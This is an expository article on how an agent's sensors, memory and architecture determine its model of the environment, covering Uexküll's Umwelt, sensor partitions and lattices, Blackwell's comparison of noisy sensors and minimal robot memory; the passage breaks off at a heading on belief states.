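# How sensors, internal state and architecture shape an agent's model of its environment and what agents can agree on

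## Agents, sensors and models of the environment

In biology, robotics and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them. Animals, people, robot vacuum cleaners and programs that read web pages and click on links are all agents. An agent has no direct access to its environment, so it has to work out what is there and what will happen next from its sensor readings and whatever its processing keeps of them. Two agents in the same place can therefore form different models of it. How much the models differ, and whether the agents can still agree, depends on which part of this process one looks at.

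### The tick and the bee

The best-known examples come from the Baltic German biologist Jakob von Uexküll. According to the European History Online page *Jakob Johann von Uexküll (1864–1944), Umwelt und Innenwelt der Tiere, 1909*, he introduced the term *Umwelt* in that book and distinguished it from an organism's surroundings. An animal's Umwelt is only the part of its surroundings that it can perceive or affect.

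Uexküll's *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934) describes how an adult female tick finds her last blood meal. She has no eyes, and uses the light sensitivity of her skin to find her way to the tip of a branch. She waits there until she smells butyric acid, which mammals' skin glands give off, and then lets go. If she lands on hair, the contact makes her run about until she reaches a warm bare patch, where she bores in and drinks. She does not taste the blood. In experiments, ticks drank any liquid of the right temperature through an artificial membrane. If she lands on something cold, she climbs back up. On this account, only three of the hundreds of effects that a mammal's body has on its surroundings matter to the tick, namely the smell of butyric acid, the touch of hair and the warmth of skin.

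Ticks respond to more than the three cues Uexküll listed. Carr and Salgado (2019), in *Ticks home in on body heat*, put ticks of two American species in a metre-long box with a temperature-controlled metal plate at each end. The ticks walked towards a plate that radiated heat as human skin does. They no longer did so when the plate was covered with aluminium foil, which radiates almost no heat, or when a small pit on their forelegs was sealed with wax. Carr and Salgado estimate that a female of one species could detect an adult human from up to four metres away under ideal conditions. Carbon dioxide in breath also starts ticks searching. These ticks can therefore locate a warm body before touching it, which the tick Uexküll described could not do. His general point still holds, because a tick responds to very little of a mammal, but the accuracy of any list of what an animal perceives depends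 on the experiments used to compile it.

Uexküll's account of the bee needed a similar correction. Experiments had shown that bees prefer to land on open shapes such as stars and crosses and avoid closed ones such as circles and squares. So Uexküll had a meadow drawn twice, once as people see it and once with stars and crosses for the open flowers and circles for the buds. He held that bees make no further distinctions of form. *Charles Henry Turner and the cognitive behavior of bees* describes the zoologist's experiments, which suggest that they do. Bees that had found honey behind vertical stripes later chose vertical stripes over horizontal ones, although the colours and spacing were the same. They could not have told the two patterns apart just by sorting shapes into open and closed.

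### The loop from world to action

Uexküll drew the link between animal and object as a circle. The animal responds to something, the response changes the thing, and the change alters what the animal senses next. Ay and Löhr (2018), in *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*, identify this circle with what researchers on embodied cognition call the sensorimotor loop. LaValle, Center and colleagues (2023), in *From Virtual Reality to the Emerging Discipline of Perception Engineering*, break it into functions, which in slightly simplified notation are these:

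- y = h(x). The world is in some state x, a complete description of the environment at one moment, including the agent's own body. The sensor map h turns x into a reading y.
- i' = φ(i, y). The agent combines the reading with its internal state i and arrives at a new internal state i'.
- u = π(i'). A rule π, the policy, picks an action u.
- x' = f(x, u). The action, together with the world's own dynamics, produces the next world state x', and h applies again.

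If the sensors are noisy, h gives probabilities of readings instead of a single reading. If the world is partly random, f gives probabilities of next states instead of a single state. When several agents share an environment, f takes all their actions as input. In every version, the policy takes i' as input, not x, so anything in the readings that φ does not carry over into i' cannot influence what the agent does.

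Internal state is what the agent retains from past readings and actions, together with its current needs and starting assumptions. A tick may need very little. LaValle and colleagues describe a limiting case, pure sensor feedback, in which the internal state is just the latest reading. Most of the tick's sequence fits that description, but one step is less clear. A tick on its branch and a tick on cold ground both detect none of the acid, hair or warmth, yet the first stays put and the second climbs. Either the tick retains something about having just fallen, or another reading (perhaps the light on its skin) separates the two situations, and its behaviour alone doesn't show which.

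Uexküll describes a hermit crab that meets the same sea anemone under three conditions. When experimenters had removed the anemones it carried on its shell for protection, the crab planted the new one there. When they had also removed the shell, it tried to crawl inside the anemone. When they had starved it, it began to eat the anemone. The crab's needs changed across the three conditions, while its sense organs and the anemone stayed the same.

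Architecture is the fixed structure of φ and π, such as which readings are combined inside the agent and how much it can store. One of Uexküll's hens had hatched a black chick of her own among white ones of another breed. She ran to help when she heard the black chick peep, but pecked at it when she noticed it among the others. He concluded that the sound and the sight had not merged into one object for her. Ay and Löhr make the same point in general terms. If one sensor is active whenever the world state lies in a set A, and another whenever it lies in a set B, then when both are active the state must lie in both sets, but whether anything in the agent draws that conclusion depends on its architecture.

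The weights of a neural network, the numbers that training adjusts, are hard to classify as either architecture or internal state. They retain something of past readings, but many systems do not change them after training. Under the definitions above, the network's layout is architecture and its learned weights are internal state that changes very slowly.

Researchers use the term "world model" in several ways. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictive models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators among them, and adds that even a policy can count as containing a world model implicitly. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) observes that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how good its generated frames look, while a reinforcement learning practitioner asks whether it improves performance on a task. *A Definition and Roadmap for World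 Models* (2026) starts from the agent's loop of observation and action, and asks for a model of the hidden state, of how observations arise from it and of how actions change it.

A somewhat weaker definition is enough for comparing animals with machines. Under this definition, a world model is the part of an agent that lets it predict what it will sense, given what it does. If the agent does u in state x, its next reading will be h(f(x, u)). The agent does not have access to x, so its model must predict the reading from i' and u. A tick that only reacts has an Umwelt but no world model in this sense, because nothing in it predicts the next reading.

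In a language-model agent, a language model reads text and chooses the next action. Text in the model's prompt usually stands in for the environment's hidden state, according to *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026). The real state may be too large to write out, so the prompt can omit evidence on which the next observation depends and include much that is irrelevant.

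### Three questions about whether a model is fixed

The question of whether an agent's sensors determine its model of the environment may be about the distinctions the agent can make, its predictions, or the internal variables that produce those predictions. A toy world from LaValle and colleagues helps to distinguish these three meanings. Two robots move on a floor of square tiles, where white tiles are free and black tiles are blocked. Each robot can turn by 90 degrees or step forward. Its only sensor measures the distance in tiles to the nearest obstacle straight ahead, and the other robot counts as an obstacle.

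Ay and Löhr call a set of world states a distinction that an agent can make if the agent's internal state is enough to decide whether the world is in that set. They build a measure-theoretic definition of Umwelt on this idea. A robot with a single reading of "three" cannot tell whether it has detected a black tile or another robot at the same distance. Better processing of that reading would not help, because the reading is the same in both cases, but further readings and movements might.

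Two robots with the same sensor readings can make different predictions. Suppose one robot's model contains only fixed tiles. It marks the obstacle as black and expects to find it there on every later visit. Another robot, whose model allows for moving things, expects that the obstacle may be gone. The readings they had at the time didn't favor either prediction.

The robots' internal variables can differ even when their predictions agree. Each robot uses its own starting tile as (0, 0) and its own initial heading as 0, so the two assign different coordinates to the same tile. After enough exploration, both will predict the same distance to the wall from a given place, but the numbers they compute it from look unrelated until someone works out the shift and rotation between the two maps.

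An observer can easily mistake which variables an agent senses. Darwin had noticed that earthworms pull leaves into their burrows by the tip but pine needles by the base, in each case the end that fits most easily, so the worms seemed to perceive shape. Uexküll reports a later test with small, identically shaped sticks coated in gelatine, which worms dragged in by either end. When experimenters dusted one end with powder from the tip of a cherry leaf and the other with powder from its stem end, the worms told the ends apart, which showed that they had been going by taste. In a wood where taste and shape always go together, worms would behave the same way whichever of the two they sensed.

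Someone who says that sensors fix the model may thus be right about the available distinctions and wrong about everything else.

### Two senses of ground truth

Calling a model wrong requires something to check it against. Engineers call this the ground truth, a term that covers two different things.

In one sense it is a reference from outside the agent, such as the label a person has attached to a photograph or the reading of a trusted instrument. LaValle and colleagues build this into their notation. The agent has its own state space and its own versions of f and h, which they call intrinsic, and separate extrinsic versions describe the world from a third-person view. An internal state is plausible if at least one state in the agent's own model fits it. An illusion is then a plausible internal state that does not correspond to the actual state of the universe.

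They illustrate this with a receiver that infers its distance from a radio tower from the strength of the signal. Strength falls with the square of distance, so the signal from a tower of power 1 has strength 1/4 at distance 2. If somebody secretly doubles the power, the receiver measures 1/2 and infers a distance of √2, about 1.4. With one tower, the receiver places itself on a circle of the wrong radius and cannot detect the error from its readings. With three towers, if somebody tampers with one, the three circles no longer meet at a point, so no position fits the readings. Redundant sensors can therefore expose some errors without outside help, but not all, because a person who controls all three towers can choose powers that are consistent with a false position.

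Human observers' models of an environment also depend on their instruments. An earlier study had concluded that radiant heat does not attract ticks, after testing them with a warm glass tube wrapped in foil and then in cellophane. Carr and Salgado rebuilt the arrangement with water at 37 °C and measured it with a thermal camera. The reading was 37 °C for the bare glass but only 24.6 °C for the cellophane over foil, not far above the 21 °C for plain foil. The ticks had therefore received almost no radiant heat. The experimenters had wrongly assumed that the wrapped tube radiated heat, and they had not noticed the mistake because people cannot see infrared.

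The outside reference is itself a model, however. LaValle and colleagues explicitly define reality as a model, and *Optimal Control of Sensor-Induced Illusions on Robotic Agents* (2025) treats it the same way. Uexküll had made the point about biology, writing that the surroundings from which an animal's environment is cut out are "nothing else but our own, human environment". A thermal camera extends that human environment, but someone still has to build the camera and decide when to trust its readings.

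In its other sense, ground truth is what several agents can check together. Suppose the two tile-floor robots can exchange messages, and one detects an obstacle three tiles ahead. It asks the other robot to move aside and measures again. If the distance jumps, the obstacle was the other robot. The test doesn't require a referee who can see the whole floor. It works because one robot can detect whether it has moved and the other can detect whether its reading has changed. Neither could check a claim about the temperature of the tiles in this way.

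Joint checking can miss errors that the receivers share. Two receivers that rely on the same tampered towers will agree on their relative positions, but both will be wrong about where they actually are. An outside reference could correct them, if one were available.

### A world for each agent, or one for all

The literature contains two opposed intuitions. One is that each kind of agent lives in a world of its own. Feiten (2022), in *Jakob von Uexküll's Concept of Umwelt*, presents this as Uexküll's considered view. On this reading, a creature's species, physiology and behaviour largely determine the structure of its world, but that world appears only in individual experience and so is private to each subject. For example, an oak is a roof to the fox that dens among its roots, a hunting ground to the ants on its bark, and cords of wood to a forester. Uexküll went further and rejected the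 belief in "one and only one world" with a single space and time for all living things.

The examples support less than that. A biologist can show that the tick picks out butyric acid, hair and warmth only by treating all three as belonging to one mammal, which the biologist can also see. The evidence for many Umwelten comes from experiments in a world that the experimenter and the animal at least partly share. Uexküll himself ended the book by proposing a single Nature behind all the environments, though he thought it could never be known. A difference in Umwelt also need not be a difference in private experience, since Ay and Löhr define an agent's distinctions without assuming that it is conscious.

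The opposite intuition is that agents that have to succeed in the same environment should develop similar models, because they face the same corrections when they are wrong. The fox and the forester will both bump into the oak if they misjudge where its trunk is, and the trunk is in the same place for both. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives some support to this intuition by proving that any agent that can reach a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals, even if it sometimes fails, must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an outsider can recover this model from the agent's choices. A bolder hypothesis is that differently built systems also come to have similar internal representations.

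How much the theorem helps depends on what the agents already share. It applies to agents that are competent at many goals, and a tick has only a few. It also assumes that the agent observes the environment's full state, so it doesn't imply that an agent must model what its sensors miss. Finally, the theorem is about predictions, so the two robots on the tiled floor could satisfy it completely and still disagree about which tile is (0, 0).

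## What a set of sensors can and cannot tell apart

Even error-free sensors rarely deliver the full state that the theorem on general agents assumes. *Filtering and Planning in Information Spaces* (LaValle, 2009) gives the example of a sensor pad at the entrance to a parking garage. The pad detects cars reliably, but its one bit of output does not show what kind of car drove over it, how fast or exactly where. This uncertainty comes from the sensor map itself, so a more accurate pad would not reduce it.

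### States that give the same reading

For a noiseless sensor map h and a reading y, the preimage h⁻¹(y) is the set of all world states that produce y. Each state produces exactly one reading, so it belongs to exactly one preimage. The preimages therefore partition the set of states, and a reading narrows the possible states to one group in that partition. LaValle illustrates this with four moving points and a detector that counts how many of them are inside a fixed region. The count can be anything from 0 to 4, so the detector sorts all arrangements of the points into five groups. A detector that also identified which points were inside would sort the arrangements into 2⁴ = 16 groups.

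Only the groups matter here, not the readings that label them. *Visibility-Inspired Models of Touch Sensors for Navigation* (2022) defines two sensors as equivalent if they induce the same partition. By this definition, Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers are equivalent.

The partition also depends on what counts as part of the state. If a robot has a map, a signal from its bumper means it is somewhere along the known walls. If it has no map, the layout of the building is part of the unknown state, and the same signal fits every combination of building and position in which the robot touches a wall. A sensor that measures distances in all directions rules out many more states. With a map, it usually leaves only a few positions that look alike because the building is symmetrical. Without one, everything beyond the sensor's field of view remains unknown.

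A corridor of four tiles can show how partitions compare. The tiles are numbered 1 to 4 from left to right and alternate between black and white. The corridor has a wall at each end, and a lamp lights its right half. A robot stands on one of the tiles.

| Sensor | What it detects | Groups of tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | black or white floor | {1, 3} {2, 4} |
| Light | dark or lit half | {1, 2} {3, 4} |
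| Left bumper | contact with the left wall | {1} {2, 3, 4} |
| Left short-range | free tiles before the left wall: 0, 1 or "more" | {1} {2} {3, 4} |
| Right short-range | free tiles before the right wall: 0, 1 or "more" | {1, 2} {3} {4} |
| Full-range | free tiles before the left wall: 0 to 3 | {1} {2} {3} {4} |

### The sensor lattice

In LaValle's terms, one sensor dominates another if its partition is finer, meaning that each of its groups lies inside a single group of the other. The left short-range sensor dominates the light sensor. A reading of 0 or 1 implies that the robot is in the dark half, and "more" implies the lit half, so a robot with the short-range sensor can work out the light sensor's reading. In general, h₁ dominates h₂ exactly when there is a function g such that h₂(x) = g(h₁(x)) for every state x. Even when g exists, a robot may not be able to compute it in reasonable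 time.

Neither the left short-range sensor nor the colour sensor dominates the other, because the first cannot separate tile 3 from tile 4 and the second cannot separate tile 1 from tile 3, which are the same colour. LaValle remarks that most pairs of sensors are incomparable in this way. The corridor's four states have 15 possible partitions, which make 105 pairs, and in 60 of those pairs neither partition is finer than the other. Of the 45 comparable pairs, 27 include either a sensor that always gives the same reading or one that identifies every tile. It therefore often makes no sense to ask which of two robots has better sensors until somebody specifies their task.

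*Sensor Lattices* (LaValle, 2019) arranges all possible sensors for a given state space in one hierarchy, ordered by how finely they partition that space. This ordering is a lattice, which means that any two sensors have a nearest common neighbour above them and another below.

A robot that carries two sensors gets the overlay of their partitions. With both short-range sensors, the robot in the corridor can identify every tile. There is also a finest partition that is coarser than both, which for the two short-range sensors is {1, 2} {3, 4}. It contains the distinctions that two robots can both make if each has only one of the sensors. Each robot can always tell which half of the corridor something is in, so they can check each other's statements about that.

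Now suppose one robot has the colour sensor and the other has the light sensor. They can again identify every tile if they pool their readings. But the finest partition coarser than both is now the trivial one, whose only cell is {1, 2, 3, 4}, so neither robot can check anything the other reports about the position, even though both sensors are perfectly accurate.

### What a task needs

An agent may not need all the distinctions its sensors offer. Sakcak, Weinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Minimally sufficient structures for information-feedback policies*, consider robots that choose each action from the latest reading alone. A policy that works for the task also partitions the world, by grouping together all states in which it takes the same action. Sakcak and colleagues prove that a sensor is sufficient exactly when its partition is at least as fine as that of some successful policy.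 The least informative sufficient sensor has one reading per action.

Suppose there is a charger on tile 1 of the corridor, and the robot should move left until it gets there. The left bumper is sufficient. The full-range sensor is also sufficient, but the robot doesn't need to distinguish among tiles 2, 3 and 4. The colour sensor is not sufficient, because tiles 1 and 3 look the same, and the robot should stop on tile 1 but keep moving on tile 3.

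Saberifar, Ghasemlou and colleagues (2018), in *Toward a language-theoretic foundation for planning and filtering*, worked this out for an iRobot Create, a small wheeled robot based on a vacuum cleaner. The robot had to follow a wall on its left without driving over a drop. It has one infrared range sensor for the wall and four for drops, and its control program has three commands: drive forward with a slight bias to the left, turn, and reverse. Saberifar and colleagues made the readings coarser step by step, and after each step they used an algorithm to check whether the readings still determined the right commands.

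They started with five arbitrary real numbers and clipped them to the ranges that the robot's software provides, 0 to 1,023 for the wall sensor and 0 to 4,095 for each of the others. As whole numbers, these take 58 bits per reading. They then applied a threshold to each sensor, which left five bits, and took the minimum of the five, which left one. The program still worked with that one bit, so it needed neither the distances nor the information about which sensor had responded. It failed only when they replaced the bit with a constant. Since there are three commands and only two possible readings, the command has to depend on the program's current state as well as on the latest bit.

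The result comes from a computation on a model with idealised sensors and applies to one task. The combined bit would not be enough for a robot that had to draw a map of the drops. But a robot with 58 bits and a robot with one bit could follow the same wall in the same way, so good performance on a task puts only a lower limit on what an agent's sensors distinguish.

Finding that lower limit is hard in general. Saberifar and colleagues prove this using graph colouring, the problem of colouring the points of a network with as few colours as possible so that linked points have different colours. They convert any network into a program that has one reading for each point and must respond differently to the readings of linked points. The smallest number of readings the program can manage with then equals the smallest number of colours. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find that number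 or even a reasonable approximation.

Several different sets of distinctions may also be enough for the same task. *Abstractions for computing all robotic sensors that suffice to solve a planning problem* (Zhang and Shell, 2020) describes a robot that has to reach a charging station without falling down a stairwell and may have started in any of three places. A camera that separates red, grey and white locations is enough. So is a distance sensor, because after two moves forward the robot is near a wall only if it started in place 2. A short-range lidar (a laser scanner) is also enough, but it identifies place 3 instead, after three moves. If the robot is allowed to bump into walls, it can reach the station with no sensor, though this takes many steps.

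Each sensor needs its own plan, and the robot can arrive without resolving all its uncertainty. With the distance sensor, for example, it never finds out whether it started in place 1 or place 3. The robot combines readings from several moments to recover distinctions that no single reading provides.

### Noise as overlapping groups

A noisy sensor can give different readings in the same state, so its preimages overlap. Zhang and Shell (2021), in *Lattices of sensors reconsidered when less information is preferred*, use the example of a world with three positions and a GPS receiver that may be off by one. If the readings run from 1 to 3, a reading of 1 means that the robot is at 1 or 2, a reading of 3 means that it is at 2 or 3, and a reading of 2 means that it could be at any of the three. The preimages {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3} include every position but overlap, so they form a cover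 rather than a partition. Zhang and Shell distinguish the size of the preimages, which reflects how many states the sensor lumps together, from the amount of overlap, which reflects its noise.

Mild noise can make a coarse sensor much less informative. LaValle's textbook section *11.1.1 Sensors* describes a sensor that reports the sign of a whole number x after a disturbance has added −1, 0 or 1 to x. Without the disturbance, a reading of 0 would establish that x = 0, but with it x could be −1, 0 or 1, and the other two readings are also compatible with x = 0. The effect is worse for a sensor that reports whether x is odd or even. If the disturbance may add 1 to x, neither reading rules out any number.

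Covers suit cases in which a robot has to succeed whatever happens. Zhang and Shell give the example of a robot that must turn left at one junction and right at another. Suppose its sensor sometimes identifies the left-turn junction but at other times gives a reading that fits both. The unambiguous reading does not help if the robot needs a guarantee, since it might get the ambiguous one every time. But if the robot is supposed not to learn something, for privacy, say, a single unambiguous reading may reveal too much. Zhang and Shell therefore define one ordering of sensors in which such extra readings make no difference and another in which they do. When there is no noise and more information never does harm, they recover LaValle's lattice.

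This way of treating noise ignores how often errors happen. If a detector can both miss an obstacle and raise a false alarm, however rarely, then both of its readings are compatible with every state, and its cover is no better than a dead sensor's. LaValle notes that such a detector may still be useful in practice, but that saying how useful requires probabilities.

### Noise as probability

The American statistician David Blackwell developed the standard method for comparing noisy sensors, starting with *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). What he called an experiment is a sensor map with noise, that is, a table of the probability of each reading in each state. As *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents his theorem, the following three statements about sensors A and B are equivalent:

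- B is a garbled copy of A. Someone who has only A's readings can alter them at random, by a fixed rule, and obtain readings with exactly B's probabilities in every state.
- Every decision strategy that is possible with B is also possible with A.
- Every decision maker does at least as well with A as with B, for any prior probabilities of the states and any losses from wrong decisions.

In symbols, the first statement is that there are probabilities G(b|a) such that P_B(b|x) = Σ_a G(b|a) P_A(a|x) for every state x and reading b. G must not depend on x, because whoever alters the reading does not know the state. For noiseless sensors, the condition reduces to LaValle's, with G as the function g.

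Two obstacle detectors give yes-or-no readings. One is wrong with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.2, whether or not there is an obstacle. If the better detector's reading is flipped with probability q, the result is wrong when a correct reading is flipped or a wrong one is not. The probability of error is therefore 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q. This equals 0.2 when q = 0.125, so the worse detector is a garbled copy of the better one. Getting the better detector by flipping the worse one's reading would require 0.2 + 0.6q = 0.1, or q = −1/6, which is not a probability.

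The theorem shows only that the better detector does at least as well, and how much better depends on the case. Suppose a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If there is an obstacle half the time, the robot errs in 10% of cases with the better detector and in 20% with the worse one. If there is an obstacle 15% of the time, the robot should ignore the worse detector and always assume that the way is clear, which gives 15% errors, while using the better detector reduces errors to 10%. If there is an obstacle 5% of the time, the robot should ignore both detectors, so the better one gives no advantage.

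One direction of the proof is easy. If B is a garbled copy of A, someone with A can garble A's readings in the same way and then apply any rule a decision maker would apply to B's. For the other direction, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) uses a geometric argument. Suppose the possible actions in a decision are B's possible readings. Someone with B can then use the strategy of repeating the reading. If B is not a garbled copy of A, nobody can achieve that strategy with A. The strategies that are possible with A form a convex set, so a flat surface separates them from B's strategy. Using the coefficients of that surface as payoffs gives a decision problem in which B does strictly better than A.

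Noisy sensors, too, are often incomparable. One detector might never miss an obstacle but raise a false alarm in 20% of clear cases, while another might never raise a false alarm but miss 20% of obstacles. If there is an obstacle half the time, both are wrong in 10% of cases. A robot would be better off with the first detector near a stairwell, but it might be better off with the second in an empty warehouse where every stop costs money. According to *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953), these two kinds of error are enough to compare sensors when there are only two states.

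A single measure of information would not settle such cases. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) explains that the important quantity is how much of the information is relevant to the decision. In the corridor, if all four tiles are equally likely, the left short-range sensor provides 1.5 bits on average, and a right-side bumper, which detects only tile 4, provides about 0.8. But a robot that has to stop on tile 4 must distinguish it from tile 3, and only the bumper does that.

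Blackwell's order is also about single decisions with given prior probabilities. *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) studies a weaker order that keeps the equation for G but doesn't require its entries to be probabilities. This allows q = −1/6, so the detectors with error rates of 0.1 and 0.2 rank as equal. With enough readings, the worse detector is just as good for finding out how common obstacles are. If obstacles are present with frequency p, it signals one with frequency 0.2 + 0.6p, so anyone who knows the error rate can calculate p. It is still worse for deciding whether there is an obstacle now.

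### A false world with the right readings

All of these comparisons assume that the list of possible states is complete. The list is incomplete for the receiver with the three tampered radio towers, because its model leaves out the towers' power levels. Under that model, each possible set of readings matches only one position, so the sensor looks perfect. If the state includes the power levels, the same readings don't rule out any position.

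*Optimal Control of Sensor-Induced Illusions on Robotic Agents* uses this to steer a simulated robot. The robot starts at (20, 30) and its goal is (40, 40). At each stage it estimates its position from the signals and moves 30% of the remaining way. A second agent, which knows the full state, controls the power of the towers and tries to bring the robot to (0, 0). It makes the robot's estimate overshoot the goal, so the robot keeps moving back. After 31 stages, the robot's estimate is within 0.005 of (40, 40), but the robot itself has moved to (0, 0).

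The paper's formula gives the power each tower needs for this. In its signal model, strength at distance d is the power divided by 1 + d², so the controlling agent has to multiply a tower's normal power by 1 + d² for the robot's true distance and divide it by 1 + d² for the false distance. The tower at (−5, −5) is about 7 units from the robot's true final position but about 64 from the position it estimates, so its power has to fall to about 1/79 of normal. The towers at (50, 10) and (20, 60) need about 2.6 and 5 times their normal power. The readings never conflict with the robot's model.

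A more careful robot in the same paper rejected any estimate that was too far from the previous one. This slowed the deception, which took 64 stages, but did not prevent it. The simulation favoured the attacker, because the robot had no defences designed against false signals and its opponent knew everything. The robot also did not compare each change in its estimate with the step it had just commanded. It moved exactly as commanded in this simulation, so if it had required the two to match, its estimate would have started correct and stayed correct, and the attack would have failed. A real robot's wheels slip, so it would have to tolerate some mismatch, and a patient attacker could stay within that tolerance.

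## What memory and action add to the sensors

The robot among the radio towers would have needed to remember earlier readings and actions to check each new position estimate against its last step. Memory and action let an agent distinguish many, but not all, world states that look the same at any one moment.

### Two rings and two boxes

Suppose a robot walks clockwise round a ring of four cells, one cell per step. Its only sensor reports whether it is next to a door or a wall. It has a map of the ring but does not know where it started.

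In the first ring, cell 1 has a door and cells 2, 3 and 4 have only walls. A single reading therefore sorts the cells into {1} and {2, 3, 4}, and a robot that retains only its latest reading can never tell the three wall cells apart. A robot that remembers all its readings can. It takes longest if it happens to start in cell 2:

| Readings so far | Cells where the robot may now be |
|---|---|
| wall | 2, 3 or 4 |
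| wall, wall | 3 or 4 |
| wall, wall, wall | 4 |

If the robot reads "door", it is in cell 1. Three readings are therefore always enough for it to locate itself, and after that it can track its position by counting steps.

The second ring has a door, a wall, a door and a wall. The readings alternate wherever the robot starts, so it gets the same readings starting from cell 1 as from cell 3, and the same from cell 2 as from cell 4. Memory cannot distinguish the cells in each pair, and walking backwards or standing still would not help either, because the ring looks the same after half a turn. A model with only two cells, in which the door leads to the wall and the wall leads back to the door, predicts every reading perfectly even though the ring has four cells.

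The robot could do better with a piece of chalk and a sensor that detects chalk. If it marked a door and walked on, it would find an unmarked door two steps later, which would rule out a ring of two cells. It still would not know whether it had marked cell 1 or cell 3, because the later readings would be the same either way.

In other cases the robot already has the sensor it needs but must act to use it. Suppose two boxes look identical to the robot's camera, but one is full of bricks. The camera's pictures are the same whether the heavy box is on the left or the right, however long the robot watches and however much it remembers. A moderate push will move the left box only if it is the light one, and the camera can detect whether it moved.

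This distinction depends on the robot's motors as well as its camera. A robot too weak to move either box could not make it, and a robot that pushed both easily would need to sense resistance. After the push, the displaced box is a record of the result as long as it stays there. If somebody puts it back, the robot has to rely on its own memory.

### Umwelt as a set of distinctions

Ay and Löhr use this kind of test to define an agent's Umwelt. Two world states w and w' are sensorily equivalent if, for every sequence of actions a₁, a₂, …, they give every sequence of readings the same probability:

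P(y₁, y₂, … | w, a₁, a₂, …) = P(y₁, y₂, … | w', a₁, a₂, …)

The Umwelt is the set of all distinctions that do not separate equivalent states. If there are finitely many states, each of these distinctions is a combination of whole equivalence classes. Cells 1 and 3 of the second ring are equivalent, but the two arrangements of the boxes are not equivalent if the robot can push.

The definition covers every action the agent could take, including those its policy never chooses, so the position of the heavy box belongs to the Umwelt of a robot that can push but never does. The definition describes what an agent could find out, which may be much more than it ever does.

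Ay and Löhr compare this inner set of distinctions with an outer set, which an observer who knows the world's dynamics can work out. The observer starts with the groups that the readings separate. If two members of a group have different probabilities of moving into some other group after the same action, the observer separates them, and repeats this until no group needs splitting. In the first ring, the readings give {1} {2, 3, 4}. The observer separates cell 4 from cells 2 and 3 because only cell 4 leads to the door, then separates cell 3 from cell 2 because only cell 3 leads to cell 4. The result is four single cells.

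The robot's own history reveals just as much in this case. The inner and outer sets always coincide when every action has one definite result, because equivalent states then lead to equivalent states. In a partly random world, the outer set can be larger. Ay and Löhr prove that it is never smaller, and give an example with five states and an agent that can only watch:

| State | Reading | Next state |
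|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 2 or 3, equally likely |
| 2 | always 0 | 4 |
| 3 | always 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 4 |
| 5 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 5 |

If the world starts in state 1, the first reading is like a coin toss. The second is too, because states 2 and 3 are equally likely, and so are all later readings, which come from state 4. Starting in state 4 or 5 also gives an endless series of coin tosses, so the agent's groups are {1, 4, 5}, {2} and {3}. The observer's groups are {1}, {2}, {3} and {4, 5}, because only state 1 leads to state 2 or 3.

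In practice, the agent may have trouble telling even its own groups apart. If the world starts in state 2, the agent reads a 0 and then random digits, but state 1 could have produced the same readings. To learn that state 2 always gives a 0, the agent would need many starts from the same state.

The agent can still base a model on its groups if the model's dynamics differ from the world's. In the world, the chance of moving from {1, 4, 5} to state 2 depends on which of the three states the world is in. But if state 1 led to state 4 in the model, instead of to 2 or 3, all the readings would have the same probabilities as before, and the agent would no longer need to separate state 1 from state 4.

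Ay and Löhr prove that there are always alternative dynamics that use only the agent's own distinctions and give the right probabilities of readings for every starting state and every sequence of actions. They pick one representative from each equivalence class and let every other member behave as the representative does. They assume that the set of world states is compact (for positions in space, this means bounded and including its boundary) and that the sensor map and the effects of each action are continuous. Every finite world meets these conditions. In a non-compact world the construction still works, but the new dynamics satisfy only a weaker technical condition.

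The two-cell model of the second ring is one such model. It is perfect only with respect to readings and can be wrong about anything the agent cannot check, such as the number of cells. The theorem shows that a perfect model exists, but not that an agent will learn it or have enough memory to use it.

### How much an agent has to retain

The safest form of memory is a record of every reading and action, but it grows with each step. With two possible readings and two possible actions, the number of possible records quadruples each time. In *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains*, Sakcak, Timperi and colleagues (2023) work out how much of the record a robot can discard.

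They treat an internal state as a label κ(η) that the robot attaches to its history η. If two histories have the same label, the robot no longer distinguishes them. The labels are sufficient if the current label, the latest action and the new reading always determine the next label:

κ(η) = κ(η') implies κ(η, u, y) = κ(η', u, y)

An internal state is "sufficient" here if the robot can update it without the record it has thrown away. For example, the average of the last two readings is not sufficient. The histories (0, 2) and (2, 0) both have an average of 1, but if the next reading is 2, the new average is 2 in the first case and 1 in the second. The robot would have to keep its latest reading as well.

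A robot that retains nothing also passes the test, because its one label never changes. The test is therefore useful only when a task requires the robot to distinguish certain histories. Sakcak and colleagues give the example of a ring-shaped room divided into regions by red and green gates, with one gate of each colour per region. An observer receives only the colours of the gates that a robot crosses, and has to judge whether the robot has kept going round in the same direction. The colours alternate if it has, but a colour repeats if it turns back, because it then crosses the same gate twice in a row.

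The observer must remember more than the current answer. The answer is yes after both "red, green" and "red, green, red", but another green changes it to no only in the first case. Four internal states are enough: no gate so far, last gate red, last gate green, and turned back. The observer therefore needs only two bits of memory, however long the history is. Merging any of the four states would lose either the answer or the ability to update it.

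This minimum is unique. Sakcak and colleagues cite an earlier theorem by Weinstein and others that any set of required distinctions has only one coarsest sufficient refinement, apart from the names of the labels. Two engineers who each design the smallest possible memory for the same judgement will group the histories the same way, even if they encode the groups differently.

A task that involves action, however, may allow several policies, each with its own minimum memory. Suppose the robot itself has to keep going in one direction, and it can move in a way that lets it through only red gates or only green ones. After a red gate it looks for a green one, and vice versa. It needs to remember only the last colour, because it never turns back under this policy. Carrying out the task therefore takes less memory than checking whether another robot has done so.

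Memory can also make up for a very simple sensor. In another of their examples, a robot stands at one end of an L-shaped corridor. It knows the shape of the corridor but not the lengths of its two arms, and its sensor reports only whether something blocked its last step. The robot moves right and then up, each time until it is blocked, and counts its steps in each direction. It then knows both lengths and its own position. If each arm could have any of 100 lengths, the robot has identified one of 10,000 possible corridors with a one-bit sensor.

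### Belief states

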